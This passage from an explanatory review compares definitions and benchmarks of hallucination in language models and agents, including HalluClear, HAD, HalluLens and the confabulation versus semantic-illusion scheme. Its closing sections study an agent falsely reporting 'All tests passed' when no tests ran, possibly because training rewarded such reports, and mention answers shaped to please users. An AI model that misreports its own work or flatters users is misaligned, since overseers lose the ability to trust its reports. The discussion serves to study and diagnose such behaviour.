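| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4 | 24.7 | 15.7 | 39.4 |
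| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3 | 44.5 | 56.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.1 | 62.9 | 51.8 | 53.8 |

The best models read visible facts almost perfectly but had more trouble predicting the effects of an action. GPT-5.5 got 25.3% of the grid questions about these effects wrong. In one game, objects drift down a river, and models tended to repeat the positions on an old notice board instead of working out where the objects had moved. An agent that relies on an outdated log makes the same kind of error.

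Acting in the game while answering often helped reasoning models, but it could increase errors on long tasks that depended on memory. The comparison between models isn't entirely fair, because the reasoning models could write 16,000 tokens before answering and the others had only 256 in total.

### When a bad action counts as a hallucination

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, study agents that operate phones and computers from screenshots. They define hallucination by the quality of an action. In a situation s, an action a is a hallucination if both of these hold:

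π(a | s) > π(a* | s)

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ

π is the probability that the agent gives to an action, and a* is the best action given what the agent can see. Q measures how well the task should go after an action, assuming the best possible choices from then on, and δ is a tolerance for small differences. The agent therefore hallucinates when it prefers a clearly worse action. The definition doesn't blame it for missing something that wasn't on the screen, but it does count a poor plan based on a correct reading of the screen. Zhang and colleagues would call that action wrong but not hallucinated.

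Since nobody can compute Q for a real phone, Jin and colleagues rely on AI judges, which they first tested on examples labelled by experts. The best judge, Gemini 3, was right on 81%. It evaluated three small agents on prompts chosen because they often cause errors, and found hallucinations in 41% to 58% of their responses. One agent's rate was 54% according to Gemini 3, but 39% and 42% according to the other two judges.

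The researchers then used about 9,000 examples to train the agents to describe the screen, relate it to the task, decide, act and check the action. Further training rewarded the right format and action. Hallucination rates, as counted by Gemini 3, fell to between 21% and 25%. For one agent, ordinary fine-tuning without the new reasoning steps lowered the rate from 57.5% to 39.2%, which was more than half of the total drop. The definition of hallucination is so broad that it is hard to tell whether the agents hallucinated less or became more skilled.

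### Definitions that include instruction errors

Researchers already disagreed about what "hallucination" meant before agents became common. In 2023, Huang and colleagues divided hallucinations into errors of factuality and errors of faithfulness. Factuality errors contradict known facts or can't be verified, such as a claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Faithfulness errors depart from the instruction, the supplied text or the reply's own logic. For example, a model departs from its own logic if it reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

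In *HAD*, Xu and colleagues expanded this scheme to 11 categories, including invented quotations from real people and needless repetition. The practical argument for such a wide definition is that users need a correct and usable reply whatever went wrong. Identifying the type of error can also help to correct it, and their detector marks the faulty words and writes a correction. But the boundaries between categories are hard to apply. Two annotators agreed on only about 81% of the candidate test examples, and the detector often confused similar categories.

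Also in 2023, Du and colleagues replaced the categories with a single definition of hallucination as any output that violates the user's instructions. They point out that a user who asks for a novel wants statements that aren't true, which a definition based on truth alone would count as hallucinations. Their definition still covers a wrong founding year, because the user asked for the right one. But it also covers almost every other failure, so a model's hallucination rate might fall only because the model has become better at keeping to word limits.

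### False in which world?

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, Liu and colleagues limit the term to false claims. They want evaluators to specify three things before counting hallucinations: a reference world that determines what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for which source to follow when sources conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and one false claim makes the output a hallucination.

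Suppose a model reads a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the passage is the reference world, but true if the real world is. The answer "221B Baker Street" would match the passage but, taken literally, be false in the real world. An evaluator can't classify either reply without knowing whether the user was asking about the story or the real world.

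Their example for agents is a payment form with two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that tries to click a "Submit" button is hallucinating, because its action implies that the button exists. An agent that reads the form correctly makes a planning error if it chooses a poor action, and an instruction-following error if it ignores the goal. These errors can be hard to distinguish in practice, since an agent that clicks "Cancel" may have either misread the label or ignored the goal.

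The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. Retrieval can supply facts found in documents, but it helps much less when an agent has lost track of what its own commands did. Teaching the agent to abstain would stop it from claiming that the button exists, but the payment still wouldn't go through.

The definition is also broad. *HalluWorld* uses it and therefore counts a miscalculated chess position as a hallucination, which many people would just call a mistake.

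### Training data as the standard

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the supplied input. They treat truth as a separate matter, which they call factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits Augenstein and colleagues with arguing for such a separation in 2024.

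A model trained on data up to September 2023 might be asked in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it answers Tokyo, the answer is false, because Paris has hosted the Games since, but it isn't a hallucination, because it matches the training data. A user might also give a model a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and ask where they took place according to the document. "Paris" would then be a hallucination, even though it is true, because it contradicts the document.

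The two problems need different remedies. Abstaining prevents hallucinations but adds no knowledge, while retrieval can correct outdated facts. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data and ask about things that don't exist. Under their definition, a claim isn't a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so popular myths don't count.

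The table applies four definitions to the pump examples. Under the false-claim definition, founding years are checked against the real world and everything else is checked against the warranty.

| Reply | *HAD*'s 11 categories | Violates the instructions | False in the reference world | Inconsistent with training data or input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year of 1974, which is on no page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
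| Founding year of 1986, a mistake on three pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 24 months for an 18-month warranty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three accurate paragraphs instead of one sentence | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| True detail added to a summary of the warranty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The added detail doesn't count as false under the false-claim definition, because the warranty neither supports nor contradicts it. A developer could reduce the hallucination count from five to three by changing the definition, without changing the model.

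### Confabulation and semantic illusion

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026) proposed limiting the word "hallucination" to confident errors and sorting those by whether rephrasing the question can produce the right answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues surveyed 24 authors of hallucination papers for it. Of these, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

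Their test repeats a question the model got wrong, using different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt succeeds, the error is a semantic illusion. The term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If every attempt fails, the error is a confabulation, unless the model expresses doubt at least once. In that case, they call the result expressed uncertainty and don't count it as a hallucination.

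In a test of two small open models answering trivia from memory, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. With an added instruction that allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, so the share of errors that counted as hallucinations fell from 98% to 68%.

This result also shows a weakness in the labels. A model can give a confident wrong answer to the original question and still be classed as uncertain because it said "I don't know" to another prompt, which the user would never have seen. Extra attempts also give the model more chances to guess correctly, so some semantic illusions may not reflect real knowledge. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that adding more wordings can turn confabulations into semantic illusions but cannot do the opposite.

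The distinction helps predict which remedies work. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only about 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend trying other wordings before adding retrieval.

The terms can be confusing because Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. If a model is right on one try and wrong on the next, they would call the error a confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion.

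### Doubt, indifference and dishonesty

Models often give an answer despite internal signs that they lack one. Huang and colleagues count such cases as hallucinations, and trace some of them to training that rewards pleasing the user. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu and colleagues classify these cases as incentive errors, not hallucinations. But their formal definition doesn't exclude them, because it covers every false claim, whatever the model's internal state.

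Some philosophers reject the word "hallucination" altogether. They argue that a chatbot doesn't misperceive the world, because its purpose is to produce convincing text. They call its output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for whether it is true. Lying usually means saying something one believes is false so that someone else will believe it, and these philosophers say a chatbot need not have that belief or that intention. They worry that talk of hallucination misleads policymakers about what the technology does.

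Their argument fits pretraining well, since the loss has no term for truth, but it fits later training less well because developers now reward correct answers and accurate statements of confidence. The philosophers also doubted in 2024 that connecting chatbots to databases or search engines would help much, but web search has since proved very effective for short factual questions. Training can make a system's output depend on what is true, whether or not the system can care about truth.

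The agent that reported "All tests passed" might have misread the log of an older test run. It might have written the sentence because reports usually end that way. Or it might have written it because training had rewarded such reports, even though its internal state represented that no tests had run. Only the last case resembles lying, and even then it would be unclear whether the agent intended to deceive anyone. A model that flatly states an answer it is 60% sure of is overconfident, but it isn't lying, because it doesn't take the answer to be false.

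A developer could show the model the log in a new conversation and ask whether the tests ran. A correct answer would show that the model can read the log, but it wouldn't prove that the original report was a lie. GPT-4 could recognise most of its own false explanations as false, though they probably weren't lies. Stronger evidence of dishonesty would be a sign inside the model that the tests hadn't run, together with false reports that become more common when they earn a reward.

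The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer log might prevent misreading, but correcting a harmful incentive requires changing the reward. In the meantime, an operator can use a program to check each report against the command log and reject any claim about a test that never ran.
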